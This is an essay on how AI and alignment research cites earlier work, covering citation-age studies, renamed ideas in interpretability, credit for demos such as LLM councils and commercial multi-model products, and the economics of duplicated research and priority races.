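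The share of references at least ten years old rose to about 30% in 2014, then fell to about 17.5% in 2021. It fell mainly because authors cited much more new work, while citing only slightly less old work. Reference lists grew by 42% over those years, so a paper with 100 references in 2014 would have had about 142 in 2021. About 30 of the 100 were old, compared with about 25 of the 142.

Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, asked whether natural language processing (NLP) was unusual. They took about 300,000 papers in 15 fields from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before or without peer review. In the four AI fields, the average age of references fell from above 12 years in 2013 to below 7 in 2022. Some of the other fields moved the opposite way:

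| Field | Average age in 2013 (years) | Average age in 2022 (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 17.61 | 7.24 |
| Machine learning | 10.91 | 7.61 |
| Language processing | 10.90 | 6.15 |
| Computer vision | 9.54 | 5.93 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 12.95 | 14.23 |
| Analysis of differential equations | 14.93 | 17.17 |

The artificial intelligence category accounts for part of the headline drop. The average for the other three categories still falls substantially, from about 10.5 years to 6.6.

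Nguyen and Eger attribute the change to growth rather than neglect. Submissions to the main computational linguistics conference rose from 664 in 2013 to 3,378 in 2022, or about 20% a year. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a field has always grown by 20% a year, and an author picks references at random from everything it has ever published. The share from the last five years is then

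1 − 1.2^(−5) ≈ 60%

and the share more than ten years old is 1.2^(−10) ≈ 16%. These are remarkably close to the 62% and 17% that Singh's team found, although the match is partly luck, since their figures span several decades and include citations to other fields. An author with no preference for new work could still produce a reference list that looks forgetful.

Growth in the number of papers can make the average age of references fall only if that growth speeds up, because steady growth gives the same mix of ages every year. Growth probably did speed up after 2013, as deep learning took over the field. The number of language processing papers on arXiv rose about 32-fold by 2022, though some of the increase came from researchers who used to publish elsewhere.

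Wahle and colleagues compared citations in language processing and machine learning with those in 20 broad fields from 1980 to 2023, using samples from a database of about 240 million papers. They found that many fields had begun to cite old work less. From its peak, the share of citations to work more than ten years old had dropped by 12.8% in language processing, 5.5% in machine learning, 4.6% in linguistics and 2.8% in mathematics. Nguyen and Eger found instead that references in mathematics were older on average in 2022 than in 2013, but they looked at one branch of mathematics on arXiv, while Wahle's team sampled the whole subject.

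To test the growth explanation, Wahle's team divided the average age of references by the logarithm of the number of papers published that year:

adjusted age = average age / log(*V* + 1)

Here *V* is the number of papers. Language processing still declined by 10.4%, and they concluded that growth was not directly causing the decline. But the adjustment is a poor test, because dividing by a larger number lowers the figures for years with many papers. If growth makes references younger, correcting for it should raise those figures. Linguistics and mathematics offer better evidence against a pure growth explanation, since they also show a decline but haven't expanded as AI has. Growth probably explains most of the fall in AI and much less of the small falls elsewhere.

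None of this shows how often authors miss something they should have cited. The age of earlier work is relevant to minimum Bayes risk decoding, where the prior art was decades old, but not to the model graders of early 2023, whose creators overlooked work only weeks or months old. Conference rules on very recent papers matter more in such cases.

### How recent a paper authors may ignore

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, which have to decide what to do when a similar paper comes out shortly before the deadline. They call such papers contemporaneous or concurrent. NeurIPS (2026), ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* and ICLR set the rules for the three largest machine learning conferences, and ACL, the Association for Computational Linguistics, sets them for its own:

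| Conference | What counts as contemporaneous | What authors owe such work | Preprints without peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Papers online after 1 March 2026 | Citation and discussion, and experiments where feasible | Same rule as for published papers |
| ICML 2026 | Works made public less than two months before the deadline | Nothing, unless the two papers share authors | No separate rule |
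| ICLR 2026 | Papers published in the two months before the deadline | No comparison, though citation is encouraged | No duty to compare, however old |
| ACL | Papers that appeared less than three months before the deadline | Citation and discussion where feasible | Authors should cite them, but reviewers excuse omissions |

Suppose one team posts a new kind of model jury on arXiv on 15 December 2025, and a second team posts nearly the same method on 26 January 2026. If the second team then submits its paper to ICML, it doesn't have to mention the first paper, which will have been public for only 44 days by the 28 January deadline.

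If the second team submits to NeurIPS instead, the first paper counts as prior work because it was online before 1 March. Reviewers can then reject the second paper for adding too little to it. For an ACL conference with a 1 March deadline, the first paper would be 76 days old at the deadline, so the second team would have to cite it but could skip a detailed comparison. Under ICLR's rule, the second team would not have to compare its paper with the first one while the first was only on arXiv.

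The six weeks between the papers therefore matter less than the time from the first paper to the second team's deadline, and the same two papers can count as independent work at one conference but not at another. ICML asks people to treat recent work as independent for the sake of fairness, without establishing what the second team had read. Six weeks is long enough to read a paper and rerun an experiment. NeurIPS counts anything that influenced a submission as prior work, whatever its date, and gives very similar submissions extra scrutiny, but only the second team knows whether the first paper influenced it.

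ACL asks its reviewers to tell authors about relevant work they haven't cited, so that they can add it before publication. An outsider may therefore be unable to tell from the final version of a paper whether its authors knew about the earlier work when they developed their technique.

None of the four rules mentions blog posts or code as prior art. ACL has the broadest rule, asking authors to cite relevant work "regardless of when and how that work was presented to the community", which would cover a forum post or a program on GitHub. ICML's rule refers to "works" and requires authors to cite any they have used, so it should cover code they built on. The NeurIPS rule on contemporaneous work refers only to papers, so a reviewer who found the same method in an old blog post would have to decide whether the post counted.

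The rules also do little to make reviewers look for earlier work in other fields. NeurIPS (2026) asks reviewers whether a submission gives relevant citations, but explicitly asks for prior work from outside machine learning only in papers built around a practical application. Someone reviewing a general paper on voting is therefore not specifically prompted to consider speech recognition research from the 1990s.

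Even a conscientious author can't read everything. ACL Rolling Review (2026), the submission system for ACL's conferences, received about 17,000 papers in May 2026 alone. Reading just the abstracts, at one minute each, would take seven 40-hour weeks. About 38% of the papers came from authors with no available publication record, and people new to a field are less likely to know its older terms.

### Renamed ideas in alignment research

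In 2023 the researcher Stephen Casper argued that AI safety researchers working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, were reinventing, renaming and repeating academic work. He had often heard people in the safety community advise newcomers to start on projects rather than read much. Only 4 of the 21 subsections in a survey he co-wrote drew substantially on that community's work, which suggests that much of the relevant research came from outside it.

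His best-documented example concerns single artificial neurons that respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. In 2012 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described features mixed together in this way as "entangled", and a large literature on disentangling them followed. In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used the terms "polysemous" and "superposition" when studying how networks represent words with several meanings. Chris Olah and colleagues, whose work was influential among safety researchers, described such neurons in 2017 and called them "polysemantic" in 2020. Their 2020 article mentioned the disentangling literature but cited none of it.

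Casper thought Olah's group had known about this literature, which would rule out independent invention of the basic idea. It is harder to say whether they only renamed it. They wrote that earlier researchers had tended to study known features in generative models, which create images or other data. Casper agreed that most of the papers concerned one type of network but didn't see why this mattered. He also acknowledged that a related 2022 paper discussed earlier work much more thoroughly. Olah's group seems to have renamed the problem and acknowledged the earlier work only in passing, but it is less clear that the methods were the same.

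Casper's other examples are weaker. To explain a network, a researcher has to guess what procedure it carries out. Casper compared this to program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program from a description or examples of what it should do. One reader replied that the comparison might be useful but that calling it reinvention was far too strong. Casper also called detecting deception in a model almost the same technical problem as detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. Another reader objected that deception is much fuzzier, because it depends on the reasoning behind a behaviour as well as on whether the behaviour is unusual.

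A third reader defended reinvention as valuable. Casper replied that he knew of no good argument for this and asked to hear one. Kobayashi's work on combining text generators offers a partial answer, since renaming minimum Bayes risk decoding led him to useful results from statistics. His example supports looking at an old problem in a new way, but it doesn't justify leaving out the old papers.

Several readers agreed with Casper and added examples. One said that safety researchers' knowledge of causality seemed to have stopped at a 2008 textbook. Another said that causal scrubbing, the safety community's method of testing an explanation of a network, closely resembled academic work on causal abstraction that had begun earlier. This reader hadn't looked closely and offered it only as a possible case of rediscovery.

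One exchange shows how easily people overstate duplication. A reader had apparently suggested that academics had already covered the same material as a causal framework developed on the forum. When someone asked where, the reader explained that the two were distinct approaches to the same question. Reinvention means finding the same answer, which is much less common than working on the same question.

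Labels can separate related work. "Mechanistic interpretability" originally referred to a kind of research, but it now also refers to a community. Some studies from the language processing community fit the term's technical definition, but people don't always call them mechanistic interpretability, so someone who searches for that term may miss them.

### Getting forum posts cited

Casper complained that safety researchers ignore academic work. Academics also have trouble finding safety research, because much of it appears only on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a related site for technical posts. A 2022 post on the Alignment Forum urged people to put their best work on arXiv, where more researchers would read it and build on it, and estimated that posting there could take less than an hour.

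Getting work onto arXiv took some people much longer. One researcher printed a detailed study of how small networks learn to a PDF and submitted it. The moderators rejected it as a blog post, and they also rejected a version in standard academic formatting. Another researcher put a long introductory series on a different site after arXiv turned it down. By contrast, an experienced academic had posted 28 papers without a problem, usually in under 15 minutes each. Authors who already write in the academic style can post to arXiv with little extra effort, while hobbyists may not be able to post there at all.

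Turning a post into a paper can take longer than writing the post. One conceptual post took less than 20 hours to write, by its author's guess, not counting earlier reading and thinking. Converting it took the author 89 logged hours and a co-author another 20 to 60. They considered the time spent adding text, figures and citations worthwhile, but not the time spent on margins and diagrams.

The same co-author had helped turn another post into a paper that researchers cited 7 times in its first year and 50 times after that. This suggests that turning a post into a paper brings more citations, although nobody knows how many the post would have attracted otherwise. He regretted putting a third piece on arXiv, because he later realised that work by Paul Christiano and others had already superseded it. Moving a post to arXiv makes it easier to find, but its author is no more likely to have found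 other people's earlier work.

Some forum users think academics should change instead. One, a former neuroscientist, called forum publishing far superior to journals in a comment on *Publish or Perish*, a LessWrong post that urged safety researchers to make their work legible to academics. The commenter argued that people discuss a forum post publicly in the comments, while experts discuss a journal article in private, and that peer review slows the exchange of ideas. Another user warned that people who skip peer review can easily believe they are making progress when a reviewer would have told them somebody had already done the work. Casper's post supports both views, because readers supplied corrections and further references in the comments, but only after he had complained that the community was missing such references.

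Nobody seems to have published a count of how often research papers cite forum posts. The studies of citation age can't supply one, because they rely on databases of scholarly works. These databases also contain errors. Nguyen and Eger checked a sample by hand and found that Semantic Scholar, which they and Singh's team both used, left out some references and assigned others to the wrong paper. To get a usable count, researchers would have to search the text of the papers for links to the forums, and they would still miss every author who read a post and didn't cite it.

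### Searching with AI

AI tools could be especially helpful for finding earlier work that describes the same idea under another name, because a language model can compare what two methods do even if their descriptions share few words. But these tools can also make up references. In 2026, NeurIPS warned authors about many cases of hallucinated citations in literature reviews, which it treats as violations of its code of conduct. A made-up reference can hide earlier work as well as fail to credit it, because a reviewer who sees a plausible citation in the right place has less reason to look for a real one.

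A fair test of such tools needs pairs of equivalent methods that nobody had connected in print when the tool's model was trained, and experts would have to find those pairs without the model's help. Someone could describe self-consistency without naming it and check whether the search returns the translation and speech recognition papers on minimum Bayes risk decoding, but a recent model may have learned of the connection from the 2023 paper that proved it.

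## How blog posts, videos and product demos assign credit

A demo is a working product, repository or video that shows a technique in use without a research paper. Unlike a paper, it usually has no reference list and no reviewers who can point out missing citations. Its audience decides who gets the credit and tends to name whoever showed them the technique, even if that person never claimed to have invented it.

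### What a demo supplies and what it omits

People can use a demo the day it comes out. Karpathy's llm-council took a few hundred lines of code, according to VentureBeat. A user can replace one of its models by editing one line of a settings file, and Karpathy invited people to have a language model change the rest of the code. Someone who wanted to try a model jury from a paper might first have to write the prompts, connect the models and collect the answers.

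Karpathy, who is good at coining short names, also gave the program one. Earlier in 2025 he had coined "vibe coding" for prompting a model to write code and accepting whatever it produces. Willison discusses that term on his blog. The council's name spread faster than the program. Language Log published a post about it by a writer who hadn't installed the program, and still hadn't when he added a link to an LLM Council community on X. A reader who tried to install it found the list of required software incomplete.

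Demos rarely come with baselines, error rates or a discussion of prior work. VentureBeat's reviewer noted that llm-council had no logins, privacy filter, audit log or way to handle outages, all of which a company would need, but didn't ask how often the council was right or whether it beat its best member.

Papers and demos overlap. *GitScholar* (Guandalino, Müller and colleagues, 2026) linked AI papers to the GitHub projects that mention them. About 77% of the papers from the year to June 2025 appeared in at least one project's description within a year, though the project didn't necessarily contain the paper's own code.

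Other people can also add what a demo lacks. *Council production layer for LLM Council pattern*, a hackathon entry, credits Karpathy and adds a way to keep score. Five roles, such as a strategist and a sceptic, each give a verdict and a prediction. Once the user knows the outcome, the program calculates each role's Brier score:

score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the predicted probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A role that gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. After a few months, the user would know which roles to trust. This is an acknowledged adaptation of Karpathy's version, and its scoring would supply some of the evidence that his lacked.

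### Why hobbyists build and share

The economist Eric von Hippel explains in *Democratizing Innovation* (2005) why people with nothing to sell invent things. Unlike manufacturers, who benefit from selling an innovation, users benefit from using it. They know their own needs in detail, and explaining those needs to a manufacturer can be harder than building the thing themselves. They lose little by sharing it, because secrecy is often pointless when somebody else knows something similar. Sharing may also lead other people to improve the invention and earn the inventor a reputation.

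Kjellberg fits this account well. According to PC Gamer, he asked his council questions such as which creator to work with next. He also wanted to keep his data away from technology companies. He later released Odysseus, a free AI workspace that people run on their own computers. 80 Level's *PewDiePie Releases His Own Self-Hosted AI Workspace Available for Free* quotes him saying he wanted people to help him keep building it. Contributors helped make it work on several operating systems, and some found security holes.

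Kjellberg was open about borrowing from products he had used. He compared Odysseus to the web interfaces of Claude and ChatGPT, and 80 Level reports that he took the idea for Odysseus's document editor from Claude. People can credit only what they know about, and a hobbyist is more likely to know about a chatbot than a paper on peer ranking.

Von Hippel's account also suggests why hobbyists' demos lack measurements. People who build a tool for their own use can stop when it satisfies them. Comparing it with nine samples from one model would mainly help other people decide whether to use it. A search for prior art is even less useful to someone who wants to read a book with four chatbots.

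The account fits less well when the builder has a large audience. Kjellberg and Karpathy were both well known before they built their councils, so they could expect attention as well as a useful tool. Von Hippel allows for reputation as a motive, but misplaced credit matters more if people share their work partly for recognition.

### How the Vicuna post became a paper

Vicuna's developers wanted academic credit from the start. The LMSYS blog post that announced the chatbot in March 2023 ended with a ready-made citation listing 12 authors. The team credited Meta's LLaMA and Stanford's Alpaca as inspirations, thanked members of the Alpaca team, and directed readers to Koala, a concurrent chatbot project at Berkeley. These credits were all for the chatbot. The team presented grading with GPT-4 as a framework they were proposing and named no predecessor for it.

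In June they turned the grading into a paper. In a footnote, Zheng and colleagues call it an extended version of the blog post. The post's 12 authors are all among the paper's 13, but the first name in the citation changed from Chiang to Zheng. The team then added two notes to the post, one announcing the new study and the other telling readers they were "welcome to read and cite this paper". On 22 June, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) promoted the paper again and added its GPT-4 grades to a public ranking of chatbots, which gave anyone who reported those scores a reason to cite the paper.

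By autumn 2024 the paper had about 2,550 citations. The blog post has no comparable count, so it is hard to tell how much the change of format helped. The paper also had more to cite, including the expert votes, the tests of bias and the name "LLM-as-a-judge", whereas the post had only described GPT-4 "as a judge".

Zheng and colleagues cited ten other works that had tried the approach, describing them as "concurrent or follow-up". That description doesn't cover work published before their own post, such as GPTScore or GEMBA. Even so, a later author who cites their paper as the origin of model grading gives them credit they didn't claim.

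### "Introduced by" Karpathy

Karpathy posted llm-council on 22 November 2025. On 16 December a user of the chatbot service 1minAI asked the company for a similar feature and wrote that Karpathy had "suggested the idea". The listing for a Google Cloud conference session described the LLM council as "Introduced by Andrej Karpathy". The hackathon entry listed the program as having 20,800 GitHub stars, which people use to bookmark projects or show approval of them.

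Karpathy doesn't appear to have claimed that the idea was new, though other people did. VentureBeat quotes him calling the program "99% vibe-coded".

The session listing's phrase "introduced by" is accurate for Karpathy's program but wrong for the technique, since Zhao and colleagues had published *Language Model Council* 17 months earlier. Karpathy did introduce many people to the idea, and the person who wrote the listing may have meant only that. It is also unclear whether Zhao's team lost anything, since some people who heard about the council from Karpathy may have searched for the name and found their paper.

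*AI as commons* (Kostakis and Tympas, 2025), an academic essay published about five weeks after Kjellberg's video, opens with his council. It presents the council as an experiment that revealed something unsettling, and uses this untested anecdote as evidence in an argument about who should control AI. It also describes the council as consisting of "multiple AI systems", although its members were copies of one model.

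### Whether promotion brings citations

Several studies have tested whether attention on social media leads to citations. AK and Aran Komatsuzaki run accounts on X that share new AI papers, usually within a week of release. For *Position* (2024), Weissburg, Arora and colleagues collected more than 8,000 papers that the two shared between 2018 and 2023. They matched each paper with one from the same year and the same conference or journal, on a similar topic and by a similar number of authors with similar citation records.

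Papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for the papers they were matched with. For Komatsuzaki, the figures were 31 and 12. The two results are not independent, because AK had also shared 65% of the papers Komatsuzaki shared.

The obvious objection is that both men pick better papers, which would have attracted more citations anyway. Weissburg and colleagues looked for this in the scores that conference reviewers had given. They found scores for 939 of 7,222 pairs and no significant difference between the shared papers and their matches. They then subtracted any remaining gap in review scores from the gap in citations:

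effect = (*C*_shared − *C*_other) − (*R*_shared − *R*_other)

*C* is the share of papers with above-median citations, and *R* is the share with above-median review scores. Suppose *C* is 60% for shared papers and 41% for the others, while *R* is 54% for shared papers and 50% for the others. The estimated effect is then (60 − 41) − (54 − 50) = 15 percentage points.

Before this correction, shared papers in the real data were 19 percentage points more likely to be in the top half for citations and 9 points more likely to be in the top tenth. The corrected effects were smaller but all significantly above zero. Weissburg's team concluded that sharing has less benefit for papers with very high citation counts. In relative terms, the benefit appears larger for these papers in the uncorrected figures, because 9 points is a large difference when only one paper in ten can be in the top tenth.

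The correction works only if the qualities that attract AK and Komatsuzaki affect review scores and citations equally. This is doubtful because a freely available model or dataset can attract many citations without impressing reviewers much. Weissburg's team also lacked good enough data to match papers by institution, and a famous laboratory's papers may be both shared and cited more because of its reputation.

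*A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) reports that scientists with more followers tend to tweet papers with higher citation impact. This could be because they choose well, because their tweets bring citations, or both.

Randomised trials avoid this problem because promoters can't choose the papers. *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial run by 11 life scientists who had an average of about 15,000 followers each at the start. For each tweet, they drew five recent articles from a journal at random, tweeted about one and left the other four alone. In the five journals with download data, people downloaded the tweeted articles 3.9 times as often as the others on the day of the tweet. After three years, the 110 tweeted articles had 7% more citations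 than the others in one database and 12% more in another. Neither difference was statistically significant, though a small effect is still possible.

A tweet in this trial led to an average of only 18 clicks on the article, so a large increase in citations would have been surprising. *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* found that one post per article increased neither visits to the journal's website nor citations. A heavier campaign may do more. Branch and colleagues describe a trial that promoted 24 articles using press releases, custom graphics and several social networks. Citations rose by 17% and 19% in two databases, and by a non-significant 11% in a third.

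These trials covered life sciences and medicine, while AK and Komatsuzaki have far larger audiences in a field where many researchers find papers on X. Their posts probably bring some extra citations, but fewer than the raw medians suggest. Nobody seems to have compared two papers that present the same technique when only one is promoted, which is the comparison most relevant to reinvention. In that situation, even a modest advantage could determine which paper later authors find and cite.

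GitHub stars predict citations better than Twitter likes did. For AI papers from the year to June 2025, Guandalino and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.374 between citations after one year and the stars of projects that mention the paper. A correlation of 1 means that both measures rank the papers in the same order, and 0 means no such relationship. In 2019, the correlation was 0.259 for stars and slightly negative for likes. Good papers may attract both stars and citations, and people can buy or fake stars, so these figures don't show that stars cause citations.

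The way Guandalino's team counted also shows how a popular demo can leave earlier researchers without credit. The team counted a project's stars towards a paper only if the project's README file, the introduction to the code, mentioned the paper. Karpathy's description of llm-council mentions no papers. A link to *Language Model Council* would have put that paper in front of many of the people who gave the project those 20,800 stars.

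### Councils and critics as commercial products

By spring 2026 two companies were selling versions of these techniques:

| Product | Launch | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Model Council | 5 February 2026 | Several models answer the same question, and another model combines their answers and points out disagreements |
| Microsoft's Critique | 30 March 2026 | OpenAI's GPT drafts a research report, and Anthropic's Claude reviews and improves it |
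| Microsoft's Model Council | 30 March 2026 | GPT and Claude each write a full report, and the user gets both with a summary of where they agree and differ |

Perplexity's version used models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0, according to AiNews' *Perplexity Launches “Model Council” to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top Models*. Analytics Insight's *Perplexity Rolls Out Model Council to Compare AI Answers and Improve Trust* reports that it was at first open only to subscribers on the expensive Max plans. Like llm-council, Model Council has a model that writes the final answer, but the coverage doesn't mention the members ranking each other. It launched 11 weeks after llm-council, which was plenty of time to copy a program of a few hundred lines, though the timing doesn't show that Perplexity did so.

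The company may equally have been following its own users. In CIOL's *Perplexity’s Model Council aims to fix the model choice problem*, the selling point is that people no longer have to switch between models and compare the answers themselves. That would fit von Hippel's pattern, in which users work out a practice and a manufacturer turns it into a product, and no single user would be the obvious one to credit.

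Microsoft's Model Council doesn't merge its two reports, according to a Microsoft help page. This avoids the loss of unusual ideas that Krishnan found in llm-council, but the user has to read both reports. Critique, a commercial form of cross-model critique, takes less effort. It is the default when a customer has enabled Anthropic's models, according to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*.

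Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, introduced Critique as "a new multi-model deep research system" in a post reproduced in TestingCatalog's *Microsoft 365 Copilot gets Critique and Council modes*. Critique was a new product, but it used an existing technique, in which one model reviews another's draft. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program* names Anthropic and OpenAI as the makers of the models. Customers need to know this because their administrators must approve the use of Anthropic's models.

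Microsoft also credited a rival, Perplexity. Its announcement, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), cites the paper behind DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks. The HBS AI Institute lists nine Perplexity employees among that paper's authors. Microsoft had a good reason to cite the paper, since the company reported that Critique had beaten Perplexity's research product by 7.0 points, or 13.88%.

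The margin is too large to be noise, with a standard error of 1.9 points, but it doesn't show how much the second model helped, because the two products may also differ in their search tools, prompts and first drafts. To measure the value of the critique, Microsoft would have to compare its own system with and without it.

### What companies owe their users

Companies can reasonably say that they owe customers a working product but not a list of sources. Most people who ask for a market report don't care who first had one model criticise another, and a history of the method wouldn't improve the report. It would also be hard to decide how far back the credits should go. Those for a council might include Zhao's team, the 2023 peer-ranking paper, older software that combined several programs, and Condorcet. Engineers who built the feature from scratch might not know any of these, and a list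 compiled afterwards could misrepresent where they got the idea.

The argument is weaker for oversight features. Customers use them to decide whether to believe an answer, and the earlier research has evidence on when these checks fail. Microsoft tells users that comparing models lets them choose an answer "with higher confidence". Kohli's results on unanimous juries and Huang's on self-correction don't cover Microsoft's products, but both would help a customer judge how far to trust agreement between models or a revised draft.

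A company could provide this without a bibliography by linking its help page to one technical note with the product's error rates, a comparison with the best single model and the main earlier work. Microsoft has more reason to publish such a note than Karpathy, who gave his program away and told people not to expect support. Microsoft charges for Copilot, and because Critique is a default, many customers will rely on it without having chosen it.

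## Whether duplicated work slows alignment research

A researcher who rebuilds an existing method could have spent the time on something nobody had tried. That lost time matters more in a field that is short of people. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that Anthropic has far more exciting research directions in alignment than researchers to work on them. But some repetition is worthwhile, because a first attempt can fail and a first result can be wrong.

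### What repetition costs and what it buys

For most oversight techniques, reinvention took little effort. A programmer can try a majority vote in an afternoon, so ten people who invent it separately waste about nine afternoons. Rediscovering known problems can waste more time. Someone who extends self-consistency without knowing that the BLEU measure favours short sentences may collect many bad results before finding out.

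Failed attempts are especially easy to repeat by accident. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, treat innovation as trial and error, with some research paths leading nowhere. If the first team to try such a path doesn't publish its failure, the second can't know about it. Historians rarely learn of these failures either, so lists of multiple discoveries understate how much effort scientists duplicate, as Dasgupta and Maskin point out in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987).

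Repetition can also expose mistakes, as it did when Huang's team reran the self-correction tests without the answer key. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that society gains nothing when someone makes the same discovery a second time, but they treat independent confirmation separately. In practice, one project often partly duplicates earlier work and partly confirms it. Two teams rarely build exactly the same thing, and the later version may be cheaper or handle a task the earlier one couldn't.

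### Five teams and one problem

Parallel work is also insurance against failure. Suppose five teams work on the same problem, each has a 30% chance of solving it, and their chances are independent. At least one team succeeds unless all five fail:

P(at least one success) = 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

Each team has a 30% chance of success, so five teams will have 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 successes on average. Only one success is needed, and the chance of at least one is about 0.83, so on average about 1.5 − 0.83 = 0.67 successes are redundant.

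Whether extra teams are worth having as backup in case others fail depends on what else they could work on. If each team independently has a 30% chance of solving a problem, a second team raises the chance of a solution by 21 percentage points, but a fifth raises it by only 7. Five teams working on five equally difficult problems would solve 1.5 on average, compared with 0.83 if they all worked on the same one. Adding the fifth team to the crowded problem makes sense only if solving it is worth more than four times as much as solving another.

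The calculation changes if the teams share a blind spot. Suppose they all rely on one assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true. If it is false, every team fails. If it is true, each succeeds 60% of the time, so each team's overall chance is still 30%. The chance that at least one succeeds is now

0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵) ≈ 49%

and no number of extra teams can raise it above 50%.

| How the teams' chances are related | At least one succeeds | Expected redundant successes |
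|---|---|---|
| Independent | 83% | 0.67 |
| All rely on one assumption that is 50% likely to be true | 49% | 1.01 |
| All succeed or all fail | 30% | 1.20 |

The teams average 1.5 successes in every row, but the more they have in common, the more often those successes coincide. The same effect reduced Kohli's nine judges to about two independent votes. Many simultaneous discoveries in a field may therefore be a sign that its researchers think too much alike. Dasgupta and Maskin make this point about similar scientists on similar projects, who will duplicate each other's successes even if they are few in number.

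Varying the approaches therefore helps more than adding teams that share the same assumption. If one of the five teams drops that assumption and tries an unrelated approach with the same 30% chance of success, the chance of a solution rises from 49% to 64%. Even an approach with a 10% chance would raise it to 54%.

### How credit steers researchers

Outside a single laboratory, nobody decides how many teams should work on a problem. Researchers choose their own problems, and the prospect of credit influences their choice. Dasgupta and David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, argue that scientists treat knowledge as a public good and hurry to disclose it, while technologists are concerned with the income it can bring. Rewarding whoever is first suits scientists because they have to publish a result to get credit for it. David (2003), in *The Economic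 Logic of “Open Science”*, explains that faster disclosure lets other people discard an unreliable finding sooner, or combine a reliable one with what they already know.

The philosopher Michael Strevens argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that rewarding only the first discoverer also distributes effort among research programmes in a way that benefits society. For example, if the five teams are equally fast and only the first to succeed gets credit, each has a chance of 83% / 5, or about 17%, of getting it. A team that moves to an equally valuable problem that nobody else is working on has a 30% chance, so ambition alone should persuade some teams to move.

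But it won't persuade enough of them. The fifth team has a 17% chance of credit but raises the chance of a solution by only 7 points, because the rest of its reward comes from beating teams that would have succeeded anyway. If its only alternative were an equally valuable problem that it had a 12% chance of solving, society would gain from the switch, but the team's chance of credit would fall from 17% to 12%. Dasgupta and Maskin reach a similar conclusion with a more general model. Society benefits whoever solves the problem, but each competitor wants to be the one who does, so competitors choose projects that are too similar.

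Neither argument describes hobbyists very well. Someone who builds a council of models to read books with has no reason to avoid a problem that many others are working on, and loses nothing if another person finished first.

### What losing a race costs

In these models, the winner gets all the credit. Hill and Stein (2025) measured the winner's actual share in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the structures of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require authors to deposit a structure there before publication. The archive records the date of the deposit but keeps the structure hidden until about the time the paper appears, usually two to six months later. If two teams deposit the same structure before either version is released, they almost certainly worked independently.

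Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. They counted the team whose structure came out first as the winner and compared what happened to the two papers. The teams' experience and prestige predicted the winners poorly. The outcomes weren't entirely random, but the comparison adjusts for recorded differences between the teams.

Losing papers received 21% fewer citations but still got 44% of the pair's total. They were nearly 20% less likely to appear in one of the top ten journals, which accounts for most of the citation gap. Among papers in the same journal, the gap was only 4%. The losers' later work also received 20% fewer citations, or 34% fewer if they were new to the field. When a well-known laboratory beat an obscure one, it received 65% of the pair's citations, but an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only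 46%.

Scientists expected much worse. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists and compared their answers with the data:

| | Scientists' estimate | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing a race between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance that the losing team still publishes | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

Researchers' fear that a rival will publish first may do more harm than the duplication. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), scientists in the most competitive races deposited their protein structures two months sooner than those working on lower-priority proteins, and their work was significantly worse. Stein (2021) reports that this pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs made them less concerned with publication and priority, which suggests that the race caused the hurry. Some journals now agree to consider a paper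 for a while after a rival has published. In a model described in Lab Manager's *How to foster innovation in science*, this reduces the temptation to rush. Some machine learning conferences offer similar protection by excusing authors from comparing their work with very recent papers.

Teams that lose a race can still produce useful work. Among teams studying proteins, those that lost before they had deposited anything took 1.4 years longer to finish than those that lost later. They used some of that time to add structures and study what the protein does, and they often built on the winner's result.

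The 21% figure probably doesn't apply to AI oversight. A protein has one correct structure, so a second paper mostly confirms the first, whereas two model juries can differ in their members, prompts and voting rules. Structural biology is also secretive, and 80% of those surveyed said they rarely or never circulate a paper before a journal publishes it. AI researchers post preprints, so a team can learn of a rival within days and change its own paper before the next deadline. Journal placement, the main cause of the penalty, should also matter less when people read papers before any conference has accepted them. But a memorable name such as "self-consistency" may draw most later citations to one version within weeks. The study also doesn't cover people who never write a paper, since both teams had to deposit a structure to be counted.

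### Keeping ideas quiet

Most scientists who delay publication are protecting their own lead, but some alignment researchers delay it because an idea that makes models safer may also make them more capable. Oversight techniques often do both. For example, voting over many answers protects a user against an unlucky mistake, but it also makes a model much better at maths.

The LessWrong users who argued about whether people had kept chain of thought quiet also disagreed about whether silence would have helped. Supporters of silence said that once the technique was public, laboratories trained models to use it, which made the models better. The better models then impressed customers and investors, whose money paid for further progress. Supporters argued that because these gains compound, an early delay could postpone much of the later progress.

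Their opponent thought the delay had made almost no difference, because people who want a model to do maths naturally try having it write out the steps. If that is right, keeping the idea secret delays its spread only until somebody else thinks of it. If other groups would find it once every six months on average, the average delay is six months, provided nobody leaks it. If ten people know the idea and each has a 90% chance of keeping quiet, there is only a 35% chance that it stays secret.

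Hiding a method may not stop rivals from finding it, because knowing that something is possible helps them decide where to look. Dasgupta and Maskin cite an estimate, from a history of the transistor, that by the end of 1947 about 25 organisations could have built one just from knowing that it could be done. Similarly, a laboratory that announces a surprising maths score gives rivals useful information even if it doesn't explain how it got the score.

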